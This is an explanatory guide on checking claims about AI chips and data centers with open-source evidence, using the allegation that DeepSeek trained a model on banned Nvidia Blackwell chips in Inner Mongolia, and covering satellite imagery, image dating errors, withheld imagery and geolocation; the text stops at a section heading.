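# Checking claims about AI hardware and training runs with open-source evidence

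## What is claimed about AI hardware and what has to be checked

Open-source evidence is information that anyone can lawfully obtain or buy, such as commercial satellite images, building permits, trade and company records, press reports, and the published files of AI models. Arms-control analysts have long used it to check what states say about their reactors and missiles. Outsiders now also use it to check claims about AI hardware, such as that particular chips are at a particular site, or that a company trained a particular model on particular machines.

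### The claim of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek, an AI developer based in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips, the most advanced AI chips made by the American company Nvidia. According to the Reuters story, which ran in The Straits Times as *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, the chips were probably clustered at DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The official also said that the US government expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that might reveal its use of the chips. A Reuters follow-up, which ran in The Standard as *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* (2026), added a prediction that DeepSeek would publicly claim to have trained the model on chips from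 Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival.

The official offered no evidence and, in the fuller Reuters text that The Telegraph India printed, declined to say how the US government got the information or how DeepSeek got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek and the US Commerce Department did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "overstretching the concept of national security", which criticized American policy but did not address the claim. Mao Ning, the foreign ministry's spokesperson, said she was not aware of the circumstances. Nobody denied the claim, but people outside the US government could not see what evidence it was based on.

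The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* had already put the number at several thousand Blackwells. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarized the alleged route, which The Information attributed to unnamed sources: someone installed the chips in data centers in countries that permit their sale, waited for an inspection to clear them, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. According to Gizmodo's *Nvidia reports of an elaborate Chinese GPU smuggling operation are far fetched*, Nvidia called this far-fetched and said it had seen no substantiation of such "phantom data centers". Reuters described the February statement as the US government's confirmation of the earlier report. It confirms the report only if the official had grounds other than those of The Information's sources. The official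 would not discuss them, so an outsider cannot tell.

The official's prediction about technical signs fits the evidence whether or not the signs turn up in the model, because their absence can be explained by DeepSeek having removed them. A checker should therefore count missing signs as evidence for neither side.

### Chips, data centers and models

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple multiplications in parallel. Developers use thousands of these chips at once, mounted in servers that sit in racks in the halls of a data center. An outsider may be able to see the equipment around the halls. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists substations, rows of backup generators, and the chillers and cooling towers that remove heat. A developer may own the data center, lease it, or rent computing time in someone else's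 without ever sending an employee there.

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a question into an answer, using a mass of data. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the model that the follow-up story named, gives 1.6 trillion weights for the larger version, which was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. DeepSeek has published these weights for anyone to download. Serving a model, which engineers call inference, means running the finished weights to answer users. Training and serving can happen on different chips, in different countries, under different owners. Epoch AI's best guess in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. A press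 release saying that a model "runs on Huawei" may therefore be true even if the model was trained on Nvidia chips.

*How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* (Mahadik, 2026) reports that US export controls bar the sale of Blackwell chips to China without a license but allow sales of the weaker H200 and H20 if the US government gets 25 percent of the proceeds. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, the controls do not appear to forbid Chinese companies from renting Blackwells that stay in data centers abroad.

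Three kinds of satellite image matter here. Optical images record reflected sunlight and look like photographs taken from above. Thermal images record emitted heat, and a working data center emits a lot of it. Radar images record the echo of pulses the satellite sends out, so they work at night and through cloud. The resolution of an image is the ground distance that one pixel covers, so a smaller number is better. The Federation of American Scientists says that picking out the equipment around a data center takes a resolution of 50 centimeters or better. At 50 centimeters, a car is a few pixels wide. The free optical images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten meters, which is enough to show that a field has been cleared but not much about what is being built on it.

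Two units describe the size of a site. IT power is the electrical power available to the computing equipment alone. If a campus draws 130 megawatts and uses 30 of them for cooling and other overheads, its IT power is 100 megawatts. The H100-equivalent (H100e) expresses computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision kind of calculation common in AI work. The H100 is an older model than Blackwell. A chip with twice the H100's peak performance counts as two. Because H100e puts different chips on a common scale, readers can use it to compare a hall full of Huawei chips with a hall full of Nvidia chips, but they cannot tell from an H100e figure which chips a hall contains.

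### Seven propositions in one claim

A checker must first work out which model and which place the official meant. The model was probably V4, but that is an inference. Reuters wrote in February of a release "as soon as next week", and the follow-up named V4 as the model about to be released, yet in mid-April CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) reported that V4 was still expected later that month. The official also named no town in Inner Mongolia, which is more than 2,000 kilometers long.

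Once the missing details are filled in, the claim contains seven propositions: the site exists; it is DeepSeek's; it was running while DeepSeek trained the model; it holds Blackwell chips; DeepSeek trained the model on Blackwell chips; DeepSeek did that training at this site; and someone broke the law.

Of these claims, the existence of a data center in the right region is the easiest to show and helps least. The most likely town is Ulanqab, where more than a dozen firms have projects planned, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). A picture of a large new data center there could show any of these firms' projects. Establishing ownership requires documents. Job ads tie DeepSeek to the town. CnTechPost described them in April as seeking people to take a data center in Ulanqab from its first construction to its operation.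 The ads surprised at least one close observer, Xu, who had assumed that the company's data centers were mainly in Hangzhou or Beijing (*Why is DeepSeek Hiring in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia?*, 2026).

But the ads appeared two months after the official spoke, and they concern a site that has not been built yet. Oladimeji (2026), in *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China*, relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek wants its one-gigawatt Ulanqab campus partly running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. That campus cannot have been used to train a model released in 2026. Either the official meant an older site in Inner Mongolia, perhaps one that DeepSeek leases, or the official was wrong about the place. A satellite image of the new campus would therefore not confirm the February claim.

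Finding the right building and seeing its fans running does not establish which chips are inside. The Federation of American Scientists, which is generally hopeful about satellite images, acknowledges that optical images cannot show chips indoors. A hall for Huawei chips and a hall for Nvidia Blackwells may look much the same from above. The owner's name does not establish the chip type either. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) relays a report from unnamed people that DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 Huawei chips into the data center it is building in Inner Mongolia.

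Finding chips in a data hall does not prove that a training run took place there, because the hall may only serve models to users. A claim that a model was "trained on" certain chips can also be ambiguous, because training can have several stages. *DeepSeek-V4* describes pre-training, then further training of separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then a last stage that merges the specialists into one model. DeepSeek could have run some of these stages on Blackwells and others on different chips, so a checker has to ask which stage the claim is about. According to the same report, DeepSeek validated one of its engineering schemes on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. This does not establish which chips the model was trained on, since the speedups given for the scheme are for inference and for the parts of training in which the model generates text.

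Proof that DeepSeek used Blackwells would still not show where it used them. In November 2026, the research group Unemployment Labs reported that V4's published weights carry a fingerprint of Blackwell chips. Its report, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), conceded that the finding does not establish where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them, or whether anyone violated export controls. Mahadik notes that some Chinese firms lawfully work remotely on computers in countries such as Malaysia, to which Nvidia is allowed to export Blackwells.

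Whether the law was broken therefore depends on where the chips are. Running the same calculation on the same chips is probably lawful in a rented hall in Malaysia, but chips in Inner Mongolia probably got there through a violation, unless somebody held a license. Even then, the violator could be a reseller or a smuggler, and Reuters said only that the training "could represent a violation".

A claim fails if something it requires is false, but confirming that requirement does not prove the claim. Training at the site requires that the site existed and was running, so a dated image of bare ground would refute the claim that DeepSeek trained the model there, but not the claim that it trained the model on Blackwells. It would be a mistake to dismiss the whole story because the official got the place wrong, just as it would be to accept all of it because the building is real.

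A compound claim can be well supported at every step and still be about as likely to be false as true. If each of the seven propositions has a 90 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all seven are true is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 percent.

### Who makes such claims, and what they gain

The February claim came during a dispute over selling the H200 to Chinese firms. President Trump had decided two months earlier to allow the sales, but shipments were stalled over the conditions. Opponents of the sales quickly cited the claim. In the Reuters story, Saif Khan, a former White House official, said DeepSeek's reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed how short of chips China was and what a lifeline the H200 would be. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, countered that selling American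 chips to China discourages Huawei and others from catching up. A government that makes such a claim may be promoting its own policy, and it can cite intelligence that nobody else may inspect. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, did so when he said that another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, had used banned Nvidia chips, as UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models* reports. Beijing has the opposite interest, and Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, presents the building boom in Ulanqab as evidence of the country's institutional strengths.

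Chip makers want to sell chips and avoid legal trouble. Nvidia benefits if people believe that its chips stay where it ships them. The US and Singaporean governments are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and Nvidia has defended Megaspeed's data centers by saying that Nvidia staff had visited them. Huawei benefits whenever a well-known model appears to depend on its chips.

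Developers benefit from publicizing the chips they use or from keeping quiet about them, depending on the chip. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, advertises in a job posting that it trained an image model entirely on Chinese chips. Keeping quiet is more common. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, reports in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* that more than 40 percent of its 4,000 most downloaded models have no recoverable public sign of which chips they were trained on. Data center builders have customers and investors to impress. Envision, an energy company, announced in August 2026 that its new campus in Ulanqab "supports the computing capacity for" a million AI chips, which would be true if the campus had enough power but no chips installed. The Federation of American Scientists found that Khazna, a builder in the United Arab Emirates, had announced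 finished steelwork at a site where images from less than three weeks earlier showed incomplete foundations.

Investors can profit directly when people believe their claims. Culper, a research firm that bets on share prices falling, claimed in May that a significant part of Nvidia's revenue comes from Chinese demand, through remote data centers or smuggling. Campaigners want a problem fixed, often a local one. In 2025, opponents of a data center run by Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee, photographed it from an airplane and counted 35 gas turbines, when the company had been offered permits for 15.

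None of these motives makes a claim false. The campaigners in Memphis had as strong an interest as anybody, but their count held up because they published the photographs and anyone could count again. A checker can use a motive to judge which way a claim is likely to err and how much of it to verify before repeating it.

### Evidence for each proposition

| Proposition | Evidence able to test it | What would count against it |
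|---|---|---|
| The site exists | Optical or radar images of known coordinates; building permits; photographs from the ground | Bare ground, or a warehouse, at those coordinates |
| It is DeepSeek's | Company, land and lease records; tenders; job ads that name the place | Records that name another operator and no DeepSeek tenancy |
| It was running at the time | Series of dated images; thermal images; records of the grid connection | No roof, cooling or power supply until after the training |
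| It holds Blackwell chips | Trade and customs records; procurement papers; court filings; pictures from inside | Documents that show other chips; too little IT power for the number claimed |
| DeepSeek trained the model on Blackwells | Traces in the published weights; the developer's technical reports | Weights that match a different chip |
| The training took place there | Testimony or internal records; as weaker support, a match of dates and capacity | A site not yet running, or too small; records of training elsewhere |
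| Someone broke the law | The export rules in force at the time; license records; indictments and judgments; the chain of sale | A license, or lawful rental abroad |

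## Getting satellite images and judging how far to trust them

Checking whether a data center stood at a certain place in January 2026 requires an image of that place, taken around that month and sharp enough to tell a data hall from a warehouse. Free images seldom meet all three conditions. Sentinel-2 images are available for many dates but show little detail. Google Earth images show more detail, but the user cannot choose their dates.

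### Free images and paid ones

The Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, and anyone can download the images from Copernicus, the European Union's Earth-observation program. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to the group's public database of large AI data centers, these images are good for detecting cleared land and new buildings.

The Federation of American Scientists used free images from Sentinel-2 and Google Earth to follow the construction of Khazna's data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In a Sentinel-2 image from 14 October 2024, the day before Khazna announced that it had broken ground, the analyst could see the outline of the site and a dark line inside it. That was enough to support the announcement, but the analyst could identify the line as the start of a paved road only from a Google Earth image taken a month later. The study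 used six Google Earth images of Ajman, taken 13 to 197 days apart. The Federation calls this site well documented, so the gaps for an obscure one are likely to be longer.

The main sellers of sharper images are Airbus, which is European, and Vantor (formerly Maxar) and Planet Labs, which are American. The Federation puts prices at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Sellers normally set a minimum area, so an image of a single building costs more than its footprint alone would suggest. Khazna's announced footprint for Ajman, for example, is 100,000 square meters (0.1 square kilometers), which would cost $1.50 at the lowest price if there were no minimum. The Federation estimates that a recent, sharp image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, so one image a month for a year could cost from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands. Epoch AI buys most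 of its images through SkyWatch, which resells images from several operators.

Planet Labs describes its imagery as daily. Its daily images have pixels about three meters wide, so a checker can use them to tell when a roof was built but not to count the equipment on it.

A customer can either buy an archive image, which the provider already has, or task a satellite, which means paying the provider to take a new image. Only an archive image can settle a question about the past. For example, DeepSeek trained V4 before releasing it in 2026, so a new image can't show the site as it was during training. The archive will contain a sharp image from the right week only if a satellite happened to be photographing the area or another customer had ordered an image. Anyone who expects a dispute about a site should start ordering images before it begins.

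Clouds spoil many optical images, free or paid. Sentinel-2 passes over a given site about six times a month. If cloud hides the site on 60 percent of passes, the chance of a whole month without a clear view is 0.6 to the sixth power, or about 5 percent. If cloud hides it on 80 percent of passes, the chance rises to 26 percent. The real risk is higher because cloudy days tend to come in runs. Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites, which are also free to use, carry radar that works through cloud, but their images are coarser and harder to read. Anyone ordering a new satellite image should ask beforehand how much cloud it can contain before the provider stops charging for it.

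### What each resolution shows

At a resolution of ten meters, one pixel covers about as much ground as a small house. A data hall 300 meters long is therefore 30 pixels long, which is enough to see its roof appear and to measure the hall roughly.

In satellite images with a resolution of 50 centimeters per pixel, backup generators appear as thin, pale rectangles in evenly spaced rows, and cooling towers appear as blocks with large round fan openings on top. Epoch AI puts the diameter of the cooling tower fans at a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, at 5.5 meters, or 11 pixels at this resolution.

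Chillers have many smaller fans, which Epoch AI counts to estimate a site's power. A fan one meter across is two pixels wide at a resolution of 50 centimeters and a little over three at 30 centimeters, so for this count the group looks for images of 30 centimeters or finer. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it counted 24 fans on each chiller using a picture from Vexcel, a company that photographs the ground from aircraft. Aircraft and drones can get closer than any satellite, but only where they can legally fly. Thermal images can help to show whether a site is running, but they are much coarser. HotSat-2, a thermal satellite that the company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a best resolution of 3.5 meters.

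Software can divide each pixel of an image into four without adding any information, so a file's pixel size does not prove how sharp the image is. Google Earth does not display the exact resolution. The practical test is to find something of known size, such as a car, and see how much detail is visible.

### Errors in genuine images

People most often misread a genuine image by getting its date wrong. In July 2024, the public utility in Memphis published a marked-up Google Earth image to show the locations of existing and planned substations for xAI's data center. The underlying image was from April 2023. A reader who assumed it was taken in July 2024 could have concluded that xAI had built nothing by then. The copyright year is no more reliable. The Federation's Google Earth image of Ajman from May 2024 has a 2025 copyright notice.

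An image's capture date and time are listed in the provider's catalog and in the metadata (the descriptive data that come with the image file). A checker can test them against the shadows in the image, because the sun's height and direction are easy to calculate for a given place, date and time. If a shadow has the wrong length or direction, the stated date or time is wrong. Shadows repeat each year, so the checker needs other evidence to confirm the year, such as a nearby building whose completion date is known.

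Map services often join images from several days into a mosaic that looks like a single picture. A user who combines the newest free images can also end up mixing dates. *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank* (Williams, 2026), an analysis for the investigative group Bellingcat, describes a case in the West Bank city of Hebron, where the Israeli army had been demolishing homes. Sentinel-2 photographed the city on 26 October 2026, but the western half of the picture did not become available until the next day. Anyone who combined the latest images on the 26th would have joined that day's eastern half to an older western half, and might have thought that the demolitions stopped at the seam. A seam can also run through a data center campus. Signs of one include roads that break off, vehicles cut in half and shadows that point in different directions. A checker who sees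 these signs should look up the date of each part and quote the date for the building in question.

Every satellite image also has some position error, usually a few meters, which hardly matters for a hall the size of several football fields. A bigger risk is marking the wrong building, since data centers cluster. While looking for a Meta site in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI found Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. Rounded coordinates make this mistake easier, because two decimal places of latitude locate a point only to about a kilometer, compared with about 11 meters for four. Chinese rules also require public maps to use a coordinate system that shifts points by an irregular amount, often several hundred meters, so a pin copied from a Chinese map of Ulanqab may land on a neighboring building in a satellite image. The checker can catch such errors by comparing two or three fixed points, such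 as road junctions, on the map and on images from different providers.

Satellites often photograph a site from an angle, which shifts the top of a tall object sideways in the image. The shift equals the object's height times the tangent of the angle from the vertical. For a hall 20 meters high at an angle of 30 degrees, that is 20 × 0.58, or about 12 meters. The hall hides a strip of ground that wide on its far side, and if there are generators there, a count from the image will be too low. The image also loses detail, since at 30 degrees a 30-centimeter pixel stretches to about 40 centimeters in the direction of view. The metadata normally include the angle, and if they are missing, visible walls are a sign of an angled view. A second image from the opposite side will reveal the hidden strip. An angled view can sometimes help. For example, Epoch AI finds the cooling of standard Amazon buildings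 hard to analyze from directly above.

Errors from sharpening are the hardest of these to see. Many satellites record a sharp gray image and a color image whose pixels are four times as wide, and the provider's software merges the two. The merged image is mostly reliable for shapes, but less so for the color of small objects. Software that uses AI to enlarge an image is more likely to mislead, because it adds details that such scenes usually contain. It can turn a gray smudge on a roof into a grid of fans that the satellite didn't record. A checker should ask for the original gray and color images and disregard any detail that appears only in the processed version.

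### Withheld and delayed images

In 2026, companies and governments restricted images of the Gulf states, where developers are building large data centers. The United States and Israel began striking Iran in late February. In early March, Planet delayed new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and adjacent conflict zones by four days. On 10 March, it lengthened the delay to two weeks and expanded the area to include all of Iran and nearby allied bases.

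The American companies Planet and Vantor both said at first that restricting Middle East imagery was their own choice. In The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*, a Planet spokesperson says that the change "is not the result of a directive or requirement from any government". Vantor said the same of its restrictions on parts of the region, and explained that its controls can include limits on who may order new images and who may buy old ones.

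On 4 April, Planet gave a different reason, telling customers that it would withhold images of Iran and the conflict region indefinitely because the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do so (Shakil 2026, Reuters). The policy applied retroactively from 9 March, and Planet would release images "on a case-by-case basis" for urgent needs or in the public interest, according to ETV Bharat's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026), an AFP story. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space security nonprofit, told Space.com in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that this appeared to be the first restriction on such a large region.

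AFP explains that US law allows the government to restrict any company headquartered in the United States that sells high-resolution satellite images, on grounds of national security or foreign policy. The companies operate under license and set up their own restrictions to avoid penalties, so the government did not have to give an order. It is also one of Planet's largest customers. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a company restricted its images voluntarily or was compelled to, and the difference hardly matters to someone trying to get an image.

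In the summer, Planet restored access to archive images of nearly 800 sites in Iran but kept its limits on most of the Middle East, including Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza, according to LB.ua's *BBC* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a BBC report from 3 July. The headline of SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), a trade-press story, suggested a broader restoration. The BBC's narrower account fits better with later reports, since Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) still described limits on Gaza and southern Lebanon on 30 November.

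The European Union delayed its free images too. Williams compared when Sentinel images were captured with when they became available, and found a 24-hour delay over four regions: the Red Sea, the Gulf of Aden, the Gulf of Oman, and an area of the eastern Mediterranean that includes Gaza and parts of Israel and the West Bank. Open-source researchers had noticed the first delays in March and April 2025. The Mediterranean delay began on 28 March 2026 without announcement. In July, after a request from the US government, the EU published a decision to delay images of the Gulf of Oman. Two weeks later it withdrew the decision from the public record, but the delay continued.

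An EU spokesperson told Bellingcat that such measures "will stay in place as long as necessary". On 5 November, after Bellingcat published its findings, the Commission confirmed it was applying "restrictive measures" but would not name the areas. It added that such measures become public only if the Council, which represents the member states, decides to publish them, according to Digi24's *CE limitează accesul la imaginile din satelit ale unor zone*.

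The American restrictions were still in force in early December and may become more formal. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times report, says the House intelligence committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole commercial imaging industry. Supporters want more control over what the companies sell abroad.

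How much this hampers a checker depends on the length of the delay. The Federation says that most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so a 24-hour delay makes no practical difference to a record of construction, and a two-week delay makes little. Indefinite withholding is a greater obstacle. Ajman lies inside the area that Planet closed, so anyone who wanted to extend the Federation's study of the site in April 2026 would have had to use other providers.

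### How gaps bias a record

Suppose a hall has no roof in an image from 8 March and has one in the next available image, from 3 July. The date bracket for the roof, meaning the interval between the last evidence that it was missing and the first evidence that it was there, is 117 days. A clear Sentinel-2 image every five days would have narrowed it to five days. If the owner claims to have finished the roof in April, the checker can neither confirm nor refute the claim.

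Selective release is worse, because the released images can mislead. If five of ten announced data centers are late and a provider releases images of only the other five, perhaps because their owners welcome the publicity, a checker will see only sites that are on schedule. More images from the same provider will not help if it chooses them the same way.

Ordinary demand produces a milder version of this bias. Customers order sharp images of places that are in the news, so the archive tends to have few images of a site before a company announces a project there and more afterwards. That makes the start of construction harder to date than the end. Sentinel-2 photographs land whether or not anyone has requested images of it, so its pictures, though coarse, are a useful check on a series of sharp ones.

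A checker can limit the damage by logging every image they looked for, including the cloudy ones and the ones a provider refused to sell. Planet closed off whole countries, so a refusal doesn't show that a site has something to hide. Radar images may be on time when optical ones are late. Williams found that the 2025 delays over the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden applied to optical images from Sentinel-2 but not to radar images from Sentinel-1. It also helps to save each image with its metadata on the day it is found. Planet's April policy applied retroactively to almost four weeks of images, so an image that a customer could open in March might not have been available in April.

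### What image sellers want

Companies that sell satellite images have a commercial interest in making them seem informative. In *Gain Greater Visibility Into Data Center Development With Spatial Intelligence* (2026), Vantor offers to monitor data centers for investors, builders, operators and utilities, some of which are also firms whose announcements a checker may want to test. Vantor says that the size of a site and its components can provide insight into its capacity. That is true within limits, but Vantor does not state the margin of error.

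Governments are especially important customers for satellite image providers. Planet has announced agreements with the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Swedish armed forces, and Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract for Exclusive Access* (2026) reports that Germany's interior ministry has bought exclusive, dedicated satellite tasking. A company with clients like these has strong reasons to withhold an image when they ask. It has much less reason to alter one, because a rival's picture of the same place could expose the change and ruin its reputation with everyone else. The known interference in 2026 fits this reasoning, since it consisted of delays and refusals. Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026) points out that a delay alone is not evidence that anyone has erased or altered a scene. Forged images usually come from someone other than the provider,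 and detecting them requires different tests.

Competition between providers therefore protects well against false images but less well against missing ones. It works only if the images come from different satellites. Many Google Earth pictures, including those of Ajman, are by Airbus, so a Google Earth view and a picture bought from Airbus may be the same photograph. The same can happen with pictures bought from resellers. The checker should look up which satellite took each picture and count sources by satellite, not by website.

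Governments can also act together, as the EU did when it delayed its images of the Gulf of Oman after an American request. A customer who turned from Planet to Copernicus for that region would have met a far milder restriction with the same American origin. Kevin O'Connell, whom NEWSru.co.il describes as head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that China could easily supply images of the areas that American companies have closed off. A Chinese image of a Gulf site would therefore be a valuable second source, but for a site in China, a Chinese provider is under the authority of a government with a stake in what the images show.

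The same caution applies to American providers in the DeepSeek case, since the claim came from the US government, which licenses them. The restrictions reported in 2026 cover the Middle East and nearby waters, and none of the four regions where Williams found delays includes any part of China. A checker can still compare Sentinel-2, Airbus and Vantor images of a site in Inner Mongolia. If all three show a building on a given date, there is little reason to doubt that it was there.

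## Finding the site and confirming that it is an AI data center

The official who made the February claim named only Inner Mongolia, a region of more than a million square kilometers. DeepSeek's job ads narrow the search to Ulanqab, but that city covers an area larger than Denmark. Sharp images of an area that size would cost far too much, so a checker has to narrow the search further first, mostly by using written sources.

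### From a place name to coordinates

Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or someone else's database. For example, it first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. Useful information can also come from companies other than the owner. The builder Mortenson has discussed its work on Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana, and the grid operator MISO has reported new loads, many of them large data centers.

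Permits often give a site's exact address. In the United States, a data center normally needs an air quality permit because its backup generators burn diesel, and the application may include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. The owner may appear under an unfamiliar name. *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* lists Meta's 740 acres at 1500 Beech Road in New Albany, Ohio, under an entity called Sidecat, LLC, so a search of land records for "Meta" could miss them. A permit shows only an intention to build, and developers sometimes apply in several places before building in one, so the checker still needs an image that shows construction at the address.

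In other countries, the checker may have to rely on tenders, planning approvals and local government notices. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a directory entry on a Huawei campus near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, cites a local government announcement about the completion of Building 2 in September 2026. The announcement identifies the building, campus and month, whereas a news story might name only "Inner Mongolia". Searches should cover every spelling of a place name, since English-language sources use both "Ulanqab" and "Wulanchabu" for the same place.

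If the documents give only a county or city, the checker searches recent images for cleared land. Sharp images of all of Madison County, Mississippi, which covers about 1,900 square kilometers, would cost about $28,500 even at $15 per square kilometer, the bottom of the price range. It therefore makes sense to search free images first, and they are detailed enough to show a large site. According to Baxtel, a directory of data centers, Amazon's two sites in the county cover over 1,700 acres, or about 6.9 square kilometers. An average site would be almost two kilometers across, or more than 180 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image.

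Bellingcat's *Tracking Your Search* describes a tool that lays a grid over the search area, so that people can divide the work and avoid examining the same place twice. A grid of squares two kilometers wide would divide Madison County into about 475 squares, which one person could examine in a day or two, and Ulanqab into more than 13,000.

Epoch AI's researchers read that some of Amazon's data centers were in Madison County, so they looked at a large part of the county in Google Earth and saw a wide area of freshly cleared land. They zoomed in and found buildings that could be data centers. They compared these buildings with an Amazon data center they had previously identified in Indiana, and the designs matched.

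This match was persuasive because Amazon reuses a standard design and the researchers already knew that Amazon was building in the county. Without reports of an Amazon project there, the resemblance would only have been a lead to check against permits or land records.

The county name also fits more than one site. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* describes a campus at Canton, and Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland* describes another at Ridgeland, in the same county. A checker who stopped at the first match could test a claim about Ridgeland against pictures of Canton. A text search would prevent this mistake, because Baxtel names both places and locates the Ridgeland site near a particular road.

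The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find even very large data centers from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic to identify in images. The Madison County search doesn't refute this, because Epoch AI started with a company, a county and a reference building. Without them, the bare earth it found could have been the start of a warehouse, a solar farm or a housing estate.

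Neighboring buildings can belong to different companies. In New Albany, the Amazon and Microsoft sites that Epoch AI found by chance share a business park with Prometheus, the Meta data center it was looking for. Google also has a site in the town, according to Epoch AI's *Google New Albany*. Prometheus stretches the full length of the park. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes it as a patchwork of traditional data center buildings, weatherproof tents and colocation facilities, which are data centers whose owners rent out space. QTS owns one of the buildings, and others are marked as Vantage's. A checker therefore can't tell whether a hall in New Albany is part of Meta's site from its location or appearance alone. Epoch AI used land use maps as well as images.

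### Matching a photograph to an overhead image

Sometimes a claim comes with a photograph or video taken from the ground, a boat or an airplane. To geolocate it, the checker has to find the place in an overhead image that matches everything in the picture. The background often helps more than the subject. GIJN's *10 Tips for Using Geolocation and Open Source Data to Fuel Investigations* describes how the investigator Benjamin Strick examined a man's selfie on a boat off Libya. Behind the man, he found military vehicles and details that identified where they were coming from.

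The checker first lists fixed features, such as the roof outline, road junctions, pylons, hills and older buildings nearby. Cranes and vehicles are of little use because they move. The checker then compares the order of the features, from left to right and from near to far, with their layout in the overhead image.

Objects that line up in a photograph are especially useful for finding where it was taken. If a pylon stands directly behind the corner of a hall, the camera was on the line through both, which the checker can draw on the overhead image. A second pair of aligned objects gives a second line, and the camera was where the two lines cross. The directions from that point to every other feature in the photograph, and the angles between them, must also match the overhead image.

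xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis is a useful example, because the Federation published both an aerial photograph taken at an angle and satellite images with coordinates. The photograph dates from 31 March 2025 and looks southwest from a position northeast of the site. From there, the southeast of the site is on the left and the northwest is on the right. The satellite image shows substations to the northeast, northwest and southeast of the main building. In a wide enough photograph from the same direction, the northeastern substation should be in the foreground, the northwestern one on the right and the southeastern one, if xAI's supplier had built it by then, on the left.

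The gas turbines allow a more precise test. In the Federation's satellite close-ups, each turbine has rounded caps at its north end, then square air filters, then cylindrical exhaust stacks at its south end. In a picture taken from the northeast, the caps of each turbine should be closer to the camera than its stacks. If the stacks are closer, the photographer was on the other side, somebody mirrored the picture, or it shows a different place.

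The checker should look hardest for a feature that would rule the match out. Many data centers have white roofs and rows of generators, so agreement on those proves little. A better test is something old, permanent and impossible to miss from the camera's position, such as a road junction or a river bank, because the match is wrong if the photograph doesn't show it. Differences in equipment usually don't rule out a match. Campaigners counted 35 turbines at Colossus in spring 2025, but the satellite image from October 2025 shows 12 at the same site because xAI had removed some in between.

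Documents can provide a separate check. The Memphis utility's marked-up image shows two of the Colossus substations, and in May 2025 the utility announced that xAI was receiving power at "the Paul Lowry site". The features in the photograph, the utility's markings and the named customer all indicate the same site.

Finally, the checker records the coordinates of the building and the camera, the direction the camera faced, the features that matched, and the source and date of the overhead image, so that someone else can repeat the work. The Federation puts Colossus at 35°3′35.09″N, 90°9′22.33″W. The extra digits help a reader find the same spot again, but the location is not that accurate, because a hundredth of a second of latitude is about 30 centimeters and the position error of a satellite image is usually larger.

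In the Gulf, publishing a photograph can endanger the person who took it. In March 2026, Dubai Police warned that people who shared content contradicting official announcements could face at least two years in prison and a fine of at least 200,000 dirhams (about $55,000). Bellingcat (2026) found videos and satellite images that contradicted several official accounts of attacks in the region, but it linked only to videos that were already widely available or that professional journalists had posted. A checker who receives an unpublished photograph of a Gulf data center should be at least as careful about publishing it.

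### Telling a data center from a warehouse

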